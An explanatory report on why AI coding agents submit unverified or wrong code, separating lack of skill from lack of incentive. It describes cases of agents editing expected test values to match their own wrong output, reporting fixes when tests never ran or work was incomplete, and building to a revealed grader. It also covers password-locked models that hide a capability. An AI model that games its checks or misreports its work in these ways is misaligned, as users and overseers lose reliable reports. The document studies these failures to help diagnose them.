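# Why AI coding agents fail to verify their work: ability and incentives

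## What does it mean for a coding agent to check its own work?

A coding agent is a large language model that uses tools to work on software. It reads files, edits code and runs commands until it decides that the job is done. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) dates the mainstream use of such tools from the release of Claude Code in February 2025.

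A coding agent can run the code it writes, so it can in principle find its own mistakes before anyone else does. Yet it often hands over wrong code and says the work is complete. Agents may be unable to write checks that would catch their errors, or they may be able to but have little reason to, either from their training or from the task.

### The loop, the scaffold and the tests

A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold or harness, turns some of that text into action. As the programmer Simon Willison explains in *How coding agents work*, the harness gives the model a list of tools, finds a tool request in the model's reply, executes it, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. According to OpenAI's *Prompting* guide, this loop ends when the task is complete or the user cancels it. In most setups the model decides whether the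 task is complete, though the scaffold can also enforce a rule. For example, *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) introduces SimpleAgent, a minimal scaffold with two actions, running Python and submitting. It rejects a submission unless the agent has run some code and the latest run ended without an error.

The usual way to check code is a unit test, a short program that calls one piece of the code with a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. The comparison is an assertion, a statement that fails if its condition is false. For a web shop that ships orders of €50 or more for free, a test might contain the line `assert shipping_fee(50) == 0`.

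A set of tests covers only a handful of inputs, so many wrong programs can pass it. Researchers therefore grade agents with hidden tests, which the agents never see. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents keep building on their own earlier code. In one session it reports, the model Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a layout engine for web pages that passed every public test but got the size of floating elements wrong. Only 2 of the public tests covered floating elements, compared with 22 of the hidden tests. A silent miss is work that an agent submits as finished but that fails the hidden tests.

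Tests of this kind are also used to train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) explains how a real software fix becomes such a task. The team takes a change that developers have already accepted, separates the fix from the tests that came with it, and undoes the fix. A script then runs the tests on the model's code and returns pass or fail. The team accepts the script only if it fails on the broken code and passes on the repaired code. In the simplest version, a teaching example in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward is 1.0 if the tests pass and 0.0 if they do not. This is an outcome reward, which depends on the final state of the code, so the score would be the same if the agent had tested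 nothing.

### One bug, step by step

Suppose a user asks for the shop's rule: orders of €50 or more ship free, all others pay €5. The agent writes

```
def shipping_fee(total):
    return 0 if total > 50 else 5
```

The code is wrong for only one amount, €50.00. To catch the error, the agent has to complete several steps, and it can fail at any of them.

A coding agent must first decide to check its work. If a line of code looks right, the agent may stop without checking it. Lack of time is rarely the reason. *Multi-step SWE* found that few failures came from running out of time, and that when the same model both passed and failed the same piece of work, its passing and failing sessions lasted about equally long.

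Next the agent must choose what to check. If it tries €30 and €80, both answers come out right whether or not the bug is there. The detection rate of a check is the probability that it reveals an error when there is one, so for this bug both checks have a detection rate of zero. In a harder task, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a program to simulate vibrating structures and tested it only on a perfect cube, and the program then failed on a distorted shape. Hamdi and colleagues, who report the case, examined 249 failed submissions and found gaps of this sort in 73.1% of them. (Language models sorted the submissions, and one submission could fall into several categories.) An assertion can also be too loose to catch an error. In another of their cases, GPT-5.6 Luna allowed a margin of error larger than the movement it was measuring, so an answer of zero would have passed.

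Even if the agent tests €50, it still needs the right expected result. If it has read "50 or more" as "more than 50", it will expect a fee of €5, the code will return €5, and the test will pass because both contain the same mistake. Kimi K3 misread a material parameter in the same way in its program and its tests, and Hamdi and colleagues found shared errors in 28.5% of the failures. More tests based on the same misreading would not have exposed these errors.

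The check must then run. An agent can test an old copy of the shop's code without noticing, or break the program that runs the tests. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes an agent that was repairing Django, a framework for building websites. Its edit broke a function that the test runner needs at startup. Neither of the two requested tests started, but the agent reported a fix.

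Next, the agent has to interpret the result. It may see one failure among forty passes and blame an old, unrelated problem. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend a program stage by stage, agents usually dismissed failures in their own tests. Passes need interpreting too, because a test can pass when the code is wrong. In another Django task that Gao studied, the agent had to make an explicit "flush" command push waiting text out to its destination. A Qwen model made every write flush automatically and left the command itself broken. The official test still passed, because it wrote some text, called flush, wrote again and then checked only that a flush had happened at some point.

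When a test exposes a real bug, the agent must fix the code. It could instead change the expected fee from 0 to 5 and leave the code alone. Kimi K3 did the equivalent when it replaced a correct expected value with a calculation that matched its own wrong output. The test itself may also be wrong and lead the agent to make the code wrong too. In *Multi-step SWE*, Qwen 3.8 Max reversed the arguments of an email command to satisfy a test it had written, which contradicted the official standard in its workspace. Or the agent may fix the bug, then tidy the function and submit without another run. Hamdi and colleagues found 15 such cases, 14 of them in SimpleAgent, whose rule checks how the last run ended but not whether the submitted code is the code that ran.

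Last, the agent reports its results. When it says "Free shipping works and all tests pass", the tests may pass even though free shipping is broken. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of real sessions, describes one in which a developer asked for a full, item-by-item re-check of a feature. The agent answered that 10 of 10 tasks were in place. The developer's next message contained an error showing that the database lacked a column the feature needed. An honest report can still make up for a poor check, since a user who reads "not tested at exactly €50" knows what to test.

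Whichever step failed, a customer with a €50.00 basket pays €5, and the user gets the same cheerful message. The session log can only partly show which step failed. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of agents left to work alone, counts an agent as having run tests if it called a standard test program or ran a Python script with assertions that writes no file in the repository. A rule like that can separate agents that ran a check from agents that never did, but it can't distinguish a test at €80 from a test at €50, and only the test at €50 would have caught the mistake.

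### Inability or lack of incentive

The question grew out of practical advice to developers. Willison's *Agentic manual testing* tells them never to assume that a model's code works until it has been executed. Anthropic's *Best practices* for Claude Code warns that "Claude stops when the work looks done" and recommends giving it a check that returns a clear pass or fail. OpenAI's *Best practices* adds that Codex can test and review its own work only if it knows what "good" looks like. Developers get this advice even though coding agents can run their own code. The advice would help whether agents lack the ability to verify their work or the incentive. A ready-made test supplies an expected result that the agent may be unable to work out, and a rule that blocks the agent from stopping until the test passes removes any benefit of stopping early.

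If inability is the explanation, the agent lacks the skill for one or more of the steps. This is plausible because knowing the right fee at €50 takes the same understanding of the rule as writing the code did, so a gap in that understanding can spoil both. Writing good tests also seems to be a separate skill from writing good code. Hamdi and colleagues measured the two separately in 15 models, counting a test as good if it accepted a correct program and rejected prepared faulty ones. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the best code, which was correct in 87.1% of attempts, but only 49.9% of its tests were good. GPT-6 Astra wrote the best tests, at 82.6%. The two scales are not directly comparable, but the change in ranking suggests that the skills differ. The models wrote these tests on request and without running anything, though, so the scores do not directly measure how well an agent detects errors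 in its own code.

On the incentive account, the model could write the test that catches the bug, and would if it had a reason to. Sion and April (2026) argue in *Who Verifies the Builder?* that when the job ends once the visible tests pass, those tests act as a reward, and the agent has no incentive to distinguish a program that passes from one that is correct. Their experiment gives slight evidence that agents leave some skill unused. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small services and tests for them. The same model then wrote tests in a fresh conversation, from the specification alone, with testing as its only job. The builder's tests caught 85.1% of 46 planted faults on average, and the fresh tester's caught 90.6%. The model could evidently have written some of the tests it left out as builder. But the tester also had a clean context and extra computation, and either could explain a gap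 this small.

"Incentive" here means whatever improves a score or the chance of task success. It implies nothing about what a model wants. The term covers two different things that are easy to confuse.

The training reward is the score that shaped the model before anyone used it. Suppose the shipping bug is a training task with an outcome reward. A test at €50 raises the score only if it exposes the bug, the agent fixes the code and the hidden tests include that amount. If the hidden tests leave it out, the unchecked answer gets full marks, and training strengthens everything that led to it, including the decision to stop without checking. With thorough hidden tests, the same reward can favour checking, because agents that check will pass more often. Developers can also use a turn-level reward, which scores single steps such as writing a valid test. Its effect depends on which steps they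 reward. OpenAI (2025) trained codex-1, the model behind its first cloud version of Codex, to run tests repeatedly until they pass, but a weak test passes as readily as a strong one.

The task incentive is what an agent stands to gain or lose by checking its work on a particular task, given the prompt, the budget and the stated grading. With a limit of ten commands, each check uses a larger share of the budget. A warning that errors will reach paying customers makes a missed bug more serious. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how much of the budget it uses, how likely an error is, how likely the check is to reveal it and how much harm a missed error would do.

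A model may also act out of habit, repeating the default it learned in training whatever the task. A model that always ended its training tasks by running the full test suite may run it after correcting a spelling mistake in a help file, and one that rarely wrote tests in training may write none for a payment system. Because habits come from training, the training reward can cause them. Raising the stakes in the prompt should change how an agent behaves if it weighs the pros and cons of testing, but not if it acts out of habit. A direct order to test might change the behavior in both cases.

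The remedy depends on whether the agent lacks skill or incentive. If it lacks skill, developers need better training data or an outside check. *ExecCritic* (2026) trains a separate agent to write tests. The tests must fail on the broken code and pass on the correct repair, and the agent's reward also depends on how well they separate good repairs from bad ones. If the agent lacks incentive, a different reward or instruction may be enough, and an instruction costs almost nothing. An outside check costs more. In Sion and April's experiment, the independent testers used between 67,000 and 126,000 extra tokens (the word fragments providers bill for) for each small service.

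Misdiagnosing why an agent fails to check its work wastes the effort spent on fixing it. An agent that misread "50 or more" and is told to test more thoroughly will write more passing tests of the wrong rule. The two explanations can also both apply to one agent, which may skip most checks because nothing rewards them and write poor ones when it does check.

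## How can an experiment tell inability from lack of incentive?

When an agent submits untested code, the session log looks much the same whether the agent couldn't have written a useful test or had no reason to write one. To tell which, researchers have to change something about the agent's situation and see how that affects its checking and its results. A simple cost-benefit rule helps identify which changes are informative.

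### When a check is worth its cost

Checking pays when its expected benefit is greater than its cost:

e × d × r × L > c

- e is the chance that the work is wrong.
- d is the detection rate of the check.
- r is the chance that the agent repairs an error once the check has revealed it.
- L is the loss from an uncaught error, as the agent's objective counts it.
- c is the cost of the check, in the same units as L.

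L depends on whose loss counts. The shipping bug costs a customer €5, but it doesn't reduce a model's reward in training if the hidden tests miss it.

Suppose an agent gets 30% of its jobs wrong (e = 0.3), its tests catch half of the errors (d = 0.5), it repairs 60% of the errors it finds (r = 0.6), and a failed job counts as a loss of 1. A check then reduces the expected loss by 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.09. If running the check counts as a loss of 0.02, the agent should run it.

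Now suppose the agent's tests catch only one error in twenty (d = 0.05). The value of a check falls to 0.009, and skipping it becomes the sensible choice. A second agent writes tests as good as the original ones, but its objective counts a failed job as a loss of only 0.1. A check is worth 0.009 to this agent too. The low-skill agent and the low-incentive agent both submit untested code, so we can't tell them apart just by seeing that they skip the check.

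The rule so far assumes that checking correct code does no harm. But an agent may break good code to satisfy a wrong test. Let f be the chance that a test fails on correct code, and s the chance that the agent then spoils the code. The rule becomes:

L × (e × d × r − (1 − e) × f × s) > c

With f = 0.2 and s = 0.5, the expected damage is 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.07. The original agent's gain shrinks from 0.09 to 0.02, which no longer exceeds the cost. The low-skill agent's gain becomes −0.061, so its tests do harm even at zero cost, and raising the stakes gives that harm more weight. *Vestrum* (2026) reports one trial in which a self-check had this effect. An automatic auditor compared a system's answers with the retrieved source material and changed 22 of them. Two answers improved and six got worse.

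This analysis is meant to help design experiments, and it doesn't imply that a model estimates e or multiplies probabilities before it runs a test. A model also can't apply the rule well without knowing the odds. In a simplified version of the choice, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026, *Calibrate-Then-Act*) found that Qwen3-8B followed the best policy 94% of the time when the prompt stated the probabilities and 23% of the time when it didn't.

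Researchers can measure several of the terms separately. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studies command-line agents that already have a complete candidate solution. It measures how often they check the solution, how well the outcome of the check matches the true result, and how often they recover from an error that the check exposes. The second measurement gives d and f, and the third corresponds to r.

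### What each explanation predicts

If an agent does run its check, the share of its work that ends up correct is:

(1 − e) + e × d × r − (1 − e) × f × s

Neither L nor c appears in this expression. Incentives affect whether the agent checks, while skill determines how much the check improves the work.

If both agents from the example have to test their work, and we ignore false alarms, the share of correct work rises from 70% to 79% for the low-incentive agent but only to 70.9% for the low-skill agent. A stronger incentive that produces more tests but almost no more correct work therefore points to inability. With the false alarms from the example included, the low-skill agent's share would fall to 63.9%.

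| Intervention | What it changes | If the agent lacks skill | If the agent lacks incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct or oblige the agent to test | The agent checks whatever the check is worth | More tests, little or no more correct work | More tests and more correct work |
| Hand it a good check | d rises, and c usually falls | More correct work | Little change if the agent can still skip the check, more correct work if it can't |
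| Hand it a correct specification | e falls, and d rises if a misreading had spoiled the tests | More correct work | Little change |
| Lower the cost or raise the stakes | c or L | Perhaps more tests, little or no more correct work | More tests and more correct work |
| Make testing the assignment | Success now depends on finding errors | Tests stay weak | Tests catch errors that the agent missed as builder |
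| Reveal the grader | d rises for graded errors, and the agent learns which errors count | More passes | More passes |
| Retrain with another reward | L during training, habits and possibly d | Little gain until the model learns to write better tests | A quick gain in checking and in correct work |

A study needs enough runs to detect a difference between conditions. By the usual standards (5% significance, 80% power), distinguishing 79% from 70% takes about 360 independent runs in each condition, and distinguishing 70.9% from 70% would take about 40,000. A 50-task experiment that finds no improvement from more tests is therefore consistent with both inability and lack of incentive.

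Giving an instruction is the easiest intervention, and it can show whether a model is capable of a behaviour. *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (2026) uses an instruction outside coding as a "capability control". An automated search had failed to find outputs with fewer claims for a verifier to check. A direct instruction to keep claims to a minimum then cut their number by 18% to 35% on four of six datasets and barely changed it on the other two. Outputs with fewer claims were therefore possible on at least four datasets, but the search had little chance of finding them because its feedback left out the number of claims. Similarly, telling a coding agent to test its work can show that the model is able to do so, but can't explain why it normally doesn't.

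Obedience is also weak evidence of a good check. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) studied reminders to verify that the scaffold inserts after each code edit. On one benchmark, after 90–97% of the reminders, agents ran a command within two turns. Some of those commands only continued the work, and those that did check something may have checked the wrong thing, like the test of the shipping rule at €80.

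Giving the agent a good test removes its test-writing skill from the comparison. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) describes the general method for models that process images and text. It measures performance on a task under three conditions: unaided, with correct answers to the prerequisite steps, and with corrupted answers to those steps. For a coding agent, the task could be repairing a bug and the prerequisite step could be writing a test. Comparing the agent's repairs using its own test with its repairs using a known good one shows how much poor tests reduce its performance. Giving it a deliberately wrong test shows how easily the agent spoils correct code, which is s in the rule.

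*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* applies a similar method to agents that build a program over a series of requests. In one setting, the agent receives the next request after a silent miss with no sign that anything is wrong. In another, it first receives an outside message that verification failed and gets one attempt at a repair. This tests whether the agent can repair a failure without having to detect it. In a review setting, a model judges a finished implementation without knowing who wrote it, which tests whether an agent could have detected the failure itself.

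A ready-made test is usually better than one the agent writes and also takes less effort, so it can improve the work of an agent that never lacked the skill to write a test. Even with a perfect test (d = 1), the low-incentive agent gains only 0.018 from checking, which is less than the 0.02 it gives up to check. If it gives up only 0.005 to run the ready-made test, it will run it. Researchers can avoid this problem by requiring the agent to run a check in every condition and varying only who wrote it. In the example, the low-incentive agent would then get 79% of its jobs right with its own tests and 88% with perfect ones. The low-skill agent would go from 70.9% to 88%, a larger gain that points to a lack of skill.

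An experiment can give an agent a reason to test well by making testing its assigned task, then compare the results with its testing during the original task. This comparison separates inability from lack of incentive only if the agent has the same context and token budget in both tasks. Sion and April's experiment did not meet this condition.

Revealing the grader is the least effective way to separate inability from lack of incentive, because it gives the agent a good check and also shows it what the score rewards. *Building to the Test* (2026) keeps all other inputs identical to the byte, so access to the grader must cause the change in the agents' behaviour. Agents without access left the requested code library incomplete, while agents with access satisfied the tests through a throwaway demo and left the library unused or missing. Such an experiment therefore needs a measure of success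 other than the tests it reveals.

### What can distort the comparison

An instruction to test often contains a hint. "Test the amount at which shipping becomes free" directs the agent to the exact line with the bug, so an improvement might come from the hint alone. Even a general reminder can do more than prompt a test. In one case in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Qwen3.7-Max had to set up request logging on a web server. After a reminder, it checked the configuration, the server's responses and the log file, and it passed. Without the reminder, it stopped before finishing its plan. The reminder may have helped because it made the agent check, or because it kept the agent working. To help separate these effects, an experiment could include control groups that receive the same information or a plain request to continue, without any mention of testing.

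If the scaffold's standard prompt already tells the agent to verify its work, an experiment that adds "please test your code" compares two instructed groups and may find no effect. The instruction's position can also matter. In the same study, moving the after-edit reminders from system messages, which carry the scaffold's own instructions, to user messages changed the average gain from 3.5 to 5.4 points on one benchmark and from 3.6 to −0.3 points on another. A result from one wording in one position is therefore weak evidence about instructions in general.

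An experiment can't show that an incentive increases checking if the agent already checks every time. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) records whether models ran the demo of the software they had just built. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in every trial, GPT-5 in 53% and Gemini Flash in none. If an incentive left Sonnet's rate unchanged, that would not mean Sonnet doesn't respond to incentives. Researchers would have to look at the quality of its checks or make checking take more effort. Gemini Flash's rate could rise, but either inability or lack of incentive could explain why it is zero.

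Models may also react to signs of an evaluation. A prompt that says "hidden tests will grade your work" raises the stakes, but it also sounds like an exam. Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, gave GPT-OSS-20B the same problems in exam-like and everyday wording. In a code-repair task with 19 items per condition, the exam-like prompts raised the share of correctly formatted answers by 26 percentage points when the model reasoned at length. The share that contained the required code patterns did not change. (These were text patterns, so nobody ran the repaired code.)

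Ahmed and colleagues also varied the incentive on arithmetic problems, praising either caution or confidence. With long reasoning, the model got 19 of 24 answers right under praise for caution and 16 of 24 under praise for confidence. With medium reasoning, there was no difference. A difference of three answers from one model is too small to show a real effect on accuracy. An experiment on coding agents should count the errors that the checks catch, because readers can easily mistake longer explanations and tidier reports for more careful work.

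Ordinary session logs are also hard to interpret, because how often an agent tests varies with task difficulty. Suppose an agent tests 20% of its easy tasks and 80% of its hard ones, and passes 90% of the easy tasks and 40% of the hard ones whether it tests or not. If there are equally many of each, its tested work passes 50% of the time and its untested work 80%. Testing appears harmful even though it had no effect. If an agent instead gave up on hard tasks before testing, testing could appear helpful even if it had no effect, because more of the untested work would be on hard tasks.

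Comparing runs of the same task removes much of this problem. *FeatureArc* did so within 161 groups of runs in which the agents' final self-tests passed in some runs and failed in others. The average pass rate on the hidden tests was 52.9% when the self-tests had passed and 47.9% when they had failed. This five-point gap suggests that the self-tests carried little information about the errors that mattered, and that many of their failures were false alarms. But the runs may have differed in other ways, such as how well the agent understood the request, so only an experiment that assigns testing at random can show what effect testing itself has.

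### Finding out what a model can do

The telling pattern also has a weakness, because it depends on d being fixed. An agent that is told to test may write one superficial assertion, even though it would have written a much better test if it had a stronger reason to. Researchers need to know how good the model's tests can get before they attribute a low detection rate to a lack of skill.

Safety researchers have the same problem when they test models for dangerous abilities, and their solution is called capability elicitation. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes ways to improve a trained model's performance, such as careful prompts and outside tools, so that evaluators don't underestimate the model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, defines the target as the score that reflects a model's full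 capabilities after a plausible amount of extra work, such as better prompts, more computation or fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples). For dangerous abilities, that amount is the work a motivated bad actor would put in, while evaluators of test writing could use the amount a software team would reasonably put in.

Any help the experiment gives the model must not supply the skill being tested. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes possessing a capability from exhibiting it. A model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt makes it perform well. For translating French words, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it could not include a French–English dictionary. By the same standard, a prompt for the shipping task could say "write thorough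 tests of every rule in the specification" but not "check that €50.00 ships free", because that gives away the answer.

Philosophers have a related distinction between competence and performance. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They treat the prompt and the scaffold as background conditions, and the model needs to succeed reliably under only one set of them. They judge "trying" by behaviour and don't assume any inner effort. The output has to change when a relevant part of the input changes and stay the same when an irrelevant part does. For example, an agent that is trying to test the shop's rule should change the amounts it tests if the threshold rises to €60, but not if only the function's name changes, so an agent that always uses €30 and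 €80 fails.

On this account, a skipped check isn't evidence of inability, because the agent didn't try. Evaluators should discard those runs and judge the agent's ability from the rest. But Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions from a model that tries only on a narrow range of problems. An agent that tests its work only on simple tasks may look far more skilled than it is.

How reliably a model must succeed to count as able depends partly on how ability is defined. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) separates accuracy, the chance of a correct answer in one attempt, from capability, the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, capability is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that writes a useful test 5% of the time therefore has a 64% chance of writing at least one in 20 attempts. Capability is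 a generous standard for an agent working alone, because the agent would have to run all 20 tests and tell the useful failure from the false alarms. Tests that share a misreading are also not independent. Harding and Sharadin's requirement that success be reliable fits better for checking one's own work.

Elicitation can show that a model has a skill more easily than it can show that the model lacks it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) notes that a model that fails all 128 attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 2.3% (3/128, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Those attempts also cover only one setup. A better prompt might work, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* acknowledges that there is no clear point at which to stop looking for one. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is really a claim about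 a test configuration if it doesn't say how researchers elicited them. The claim that a model can't write good tests therefore means little without the prompt, the tools and the number of attempts.

Fine-tuning can bring out skills that prompting does not, and Greenblatt and colleagues tested how well it does this. They trained models to perform well only if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single good example was often enough to recover most of it. Reinforcement learning also recovered much of the hidden coding skill. The ability to explain what was wrong with a piece of code was harder to recover. After training on reference explanations, the model still performed well below its level with the password.

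For coding agents, this suggests looking at how much training it takes to change the behavior. If a model writes good tests for unfamiliar programs after training on a handful of examples, it probably had most of the skill already. If it needs a long training run, the training may have taught the skill, or may have slowly brought out one the model already had. Greenblatt and colleagues knew their models had the hidden skill because they had put it there, but nobody can be sure of that with an ordinary coding agent.

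## How often do coding agents check, and with what?

An experiment on checking needs a baseline of what agents do when nobody has changed their instructions or their task. The fullest one comes from the end of 2025. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, examined 3,000 recorded runs, in which six models each attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each task is a real bug report or request (an "issue") from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the text of the issue and a copy of the project from before the fix. Hidden tests then determine whether the agent's change solves the issue without breaking anything else.

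The runs used mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold. Its only tool is a command line and it has no separate testing stage, so the model decides whether, when and how to test. The standard prompt encourages testing in one line: "Test edge cases to ensure your fix is robust." The results therefore describe models that were encouraged to test without being required or helped to do so.

### Test files and their contents

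Chen and colleagues counted the new test files that each agent wrote, and the assertions and print statements inside them. Unlike an assertion, a print statement only shows a value, so the model has to decide whether it is right.

| Model | Issues solved | Issues with a new test file | Assertions per issue | Printed values per issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 83.6% | 5.2 | 20.2 |
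| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 62.0% | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8% | 2.4% | – | – |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 63.4% | 97.6% | 3.1 | 20.0 |
| MiniMax M2 | 61.0% | 98.6% | 6.3 | 34.2 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 60.0% | 88.4% | 3.5 | 17.4 |

The last two columns are averages over the issues where the model wrote a test file. GPT-5.2 wrote one for only 12 issues, too few for a comparison.

GPT-5.2 came within three percentage points of the best model while writing almost no test files, and the three models that wrote them most often solved the fewest issues. So a model can score well on this benchmark without leaving test files behind. We can't conclude that writing tests does harm, because the comparison covers only six models, which differ in many other ways.

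In the files, printed values outnumbered assertions by five to one (44,196 to 8,796). There were about 8,000 files, so an average file held roughly one assertion. For the shop's shipping rule, such a file might contain `print(shipping_fee(50))`, which displays 5 without failing. The agent catches the bug only if it reads the 5, which is easy to miss in a long page of output, and remembers that a €50 order should ship free.

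Printing is useful, though, because the agent doesn't need to know the right answer before it runs the code, and it may reread the specification if a value looks odd. Printing also helps the agent learn how unfamiliar code behaves, and Chen and colleagues connect the printed values with this kind of exploration. The timing of the test files is consistent with this. On average, the first appeared about 40% of the way through a run, early enough to reproduce the bug or explore the code, and the last appeared at about 80%. Some of these files were probably never meant to verify a finished repair.

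A file that only prints will also end normally whatever it prints. When Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro ran their test files, only about 8–12% of the runs ended with an error code, compared with 21–31% for Kimi, MiniMax and DeepSeek. The lower figure could mean better code, or just files with little in them that could fail. (A missing package also produces an error code, so the higher figure doesn't count bugs either.)

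In each of the five models, between 51.5% and 59.7% of the assertions the agents wrote checked for one exact value, as in `assert shipping_fee(50) == 0`. Another 15–20% were sanity checks, for example that a result exists or has the right type, and 17–23% checked some property of the result. Less than 10% allowed a range, allowed a small deviation or expected a particular error. An exact assertion helps only if the expected value is right, and a sanity check such as `assert shipping_fee(50) is not None` passes with the bug in place. The form of an assertion is therefore a weak indicator of how often it detects bugs.

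### A model without test files may still be checking

Chen and colleagues counted only new Python files whose names start with "test" or end in "_test.py" or "tests.py", so the table's 2.4% for GPT-5.2 doesn't measure how much of its work it verified. An agent could check the shipping rule by running the project's existing tests, adding a line to one of them, calling the function in a one-line command, or writing a script called `check_fee.py`. Any of these could have caught the bug, but none would have been counted. Chen and colleagues list existing tests and inline checks as outside their scope.

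GPT-5.2 probably had fewer occasions to check, since it averaged about 20 calls to the model per issue, while Gemini, Kimi and DeepSeek averaged between 40 and 47. But 20 calls are plenty to include a test run, and GPT-5.2 could write test files, since it wrote one for most issues when Chen and colleagues changed the prompt to ask for it. Kimi's 97.6% overstates how much it checked, because a file of print statements from early in the run counts as much as a test of the final repair.

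Looking at commands instead of files has the same problem. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,500 runs on the same 500 tasks, with the newer models Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 in three scaffolds. The researchers searched the last five actions of each run for a recognised validation command that came after the final change to the source code, and found none in 61.8% of runs. Some of those runs may still have been verified, because an agent that ran its tests and then spent six actions tidying up and writing a summary would count among them. Solved runs lacked such a command slightly more often than failed runs (63.2% compared with 58.2%), but the reverse was true on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. Shu and colleagues do not treat a missing command as a sign of failure.

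The measured rate of checking depends heavily on the rule used to count checks. A second measure in the same study counted runs in which any validation command passed at any point, and found only 1.4% to 4.4%, depending on the model and scaffold. Those agents solved 64% to 78% of their tasks, so the rule probably missed most successful checks. A reader who saw only this number would conclude that coding agents hardly ever test.

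Evidence from outside benchmarks is even more limited. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) examines commits, the saved sets of changes in a project's history. Of 48,563 commits by coding agents, 22.7% added or changed a test file, compared with 13.1% of about 1.2 million other commits. In projects created in 2025, both shares were lower (19.5% and 9.9%), but the agents' share was still about twice as large. This at least counts against the idea that agents neglect tests more than human developers do. But changes to test files are a weak measure of verification. They can miss temporary tests that an agent deletes before it commits, and existing tests that it runs without changing. They can also count an old test that an agent updated only because a user told it to.

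All of these figures describe models that have since been replaced, and the oldest figures are from late 2025. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, from late 2026, agents ran tests on nearly every request. That study also used mini-SWE-agent, with models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Its rule for counting test runs is broader than Chen and colleagues' count of new files, which explains at least part of the difference. A change in the models may explain the rest.

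### Do stronger models check more?

*Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* concludes, roughly, that checking comes with general ability. If so, a model that skips it might simply be a weak model, and the problem would shrink as models improve. In the paper's experiment, six models each built the same small task-management server 15 times, with identical instructions except for the format of the design document. The share of trials in which the agent ran the finished program's demo at least once ranged from 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to zero for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

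GPT-5 ran the demo in only about half of its trials but still averaged 0.7 failed demo runs per trial. Running the program often exposed a fault, so GPT-5 risked missing faults when it skipped the demo.

The rates follow ability only loosely. Sonnet 4.6 also served as the judge and scored every program out of ten, which may have favoured its own work. The average scores put the builders in a different order:

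| Model | Ran its program | Average quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 8.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 6.55 |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 7.08 |
| GPT-5-mini | 40% | 6.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20% | 6.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 6.35 |

Haiku checked more often than GPT-5 but produced worse programs, and Gemini Flash never ran its demo but scored above Gemini Pro. The rank correlation between checking frequency and score is about 0.77, which isn't significant at the usual 5% level with only six models. The score also partly depends on checking, because an agent that runs its program and fixes the problems it finds should end up with a better program.

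The results divide more clearly by the company that made the model. Both Anthropic models ran their programs more often than both OpenAI models, and both OpenAI models more often than both Google models. Within each company, the larger model checked more. Ability may therefore play some part, but the gaps between companies look more like different habits learned in training. With 15 trials per model, the smaller gaps, such as the two-trial gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, could be luck, but a gap of 15 to 0 can't be.

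Besides running the demo, an agent can check its work with the TypeScript compiler, which can reveal a misspelt name or a wrong data type but not a wrong shipping fee. Gemini Flash called the compiler about twice per trial, Sonnet 5.1 times and Haiku 8.6 times. Haiku, the weaker of the two Anthropic models, checked more than Sonnet by this count, mostly because it had more errors to fix.

GPT-5.2's results in Chen and colleagues' study also fit poorly with a simple link between model strength and test writing. Stronger models check more in some pairs of models and for some kinds of check, but the evidence doesn't support this as a general rule.

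### Why more checking can go with success between agents but not within one

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) provides the best evidence of a link between checking and success. Mehtiyev and Assunção analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents, again on SWE-bench Verified, counting each pairing of a model with a scaffold as one agent. They classified every step by type and calculated the share spent on validation. This measure is broader than a count of new test files because it includes passing test runs, failing test runs and scripts that reproduced the bug. Agents with a higher share tended to solve more tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.50. Claude Opus 4.5 in the Sonar scaffold had both the highest share, 39.3%, and the highest success rate, 79.2%.

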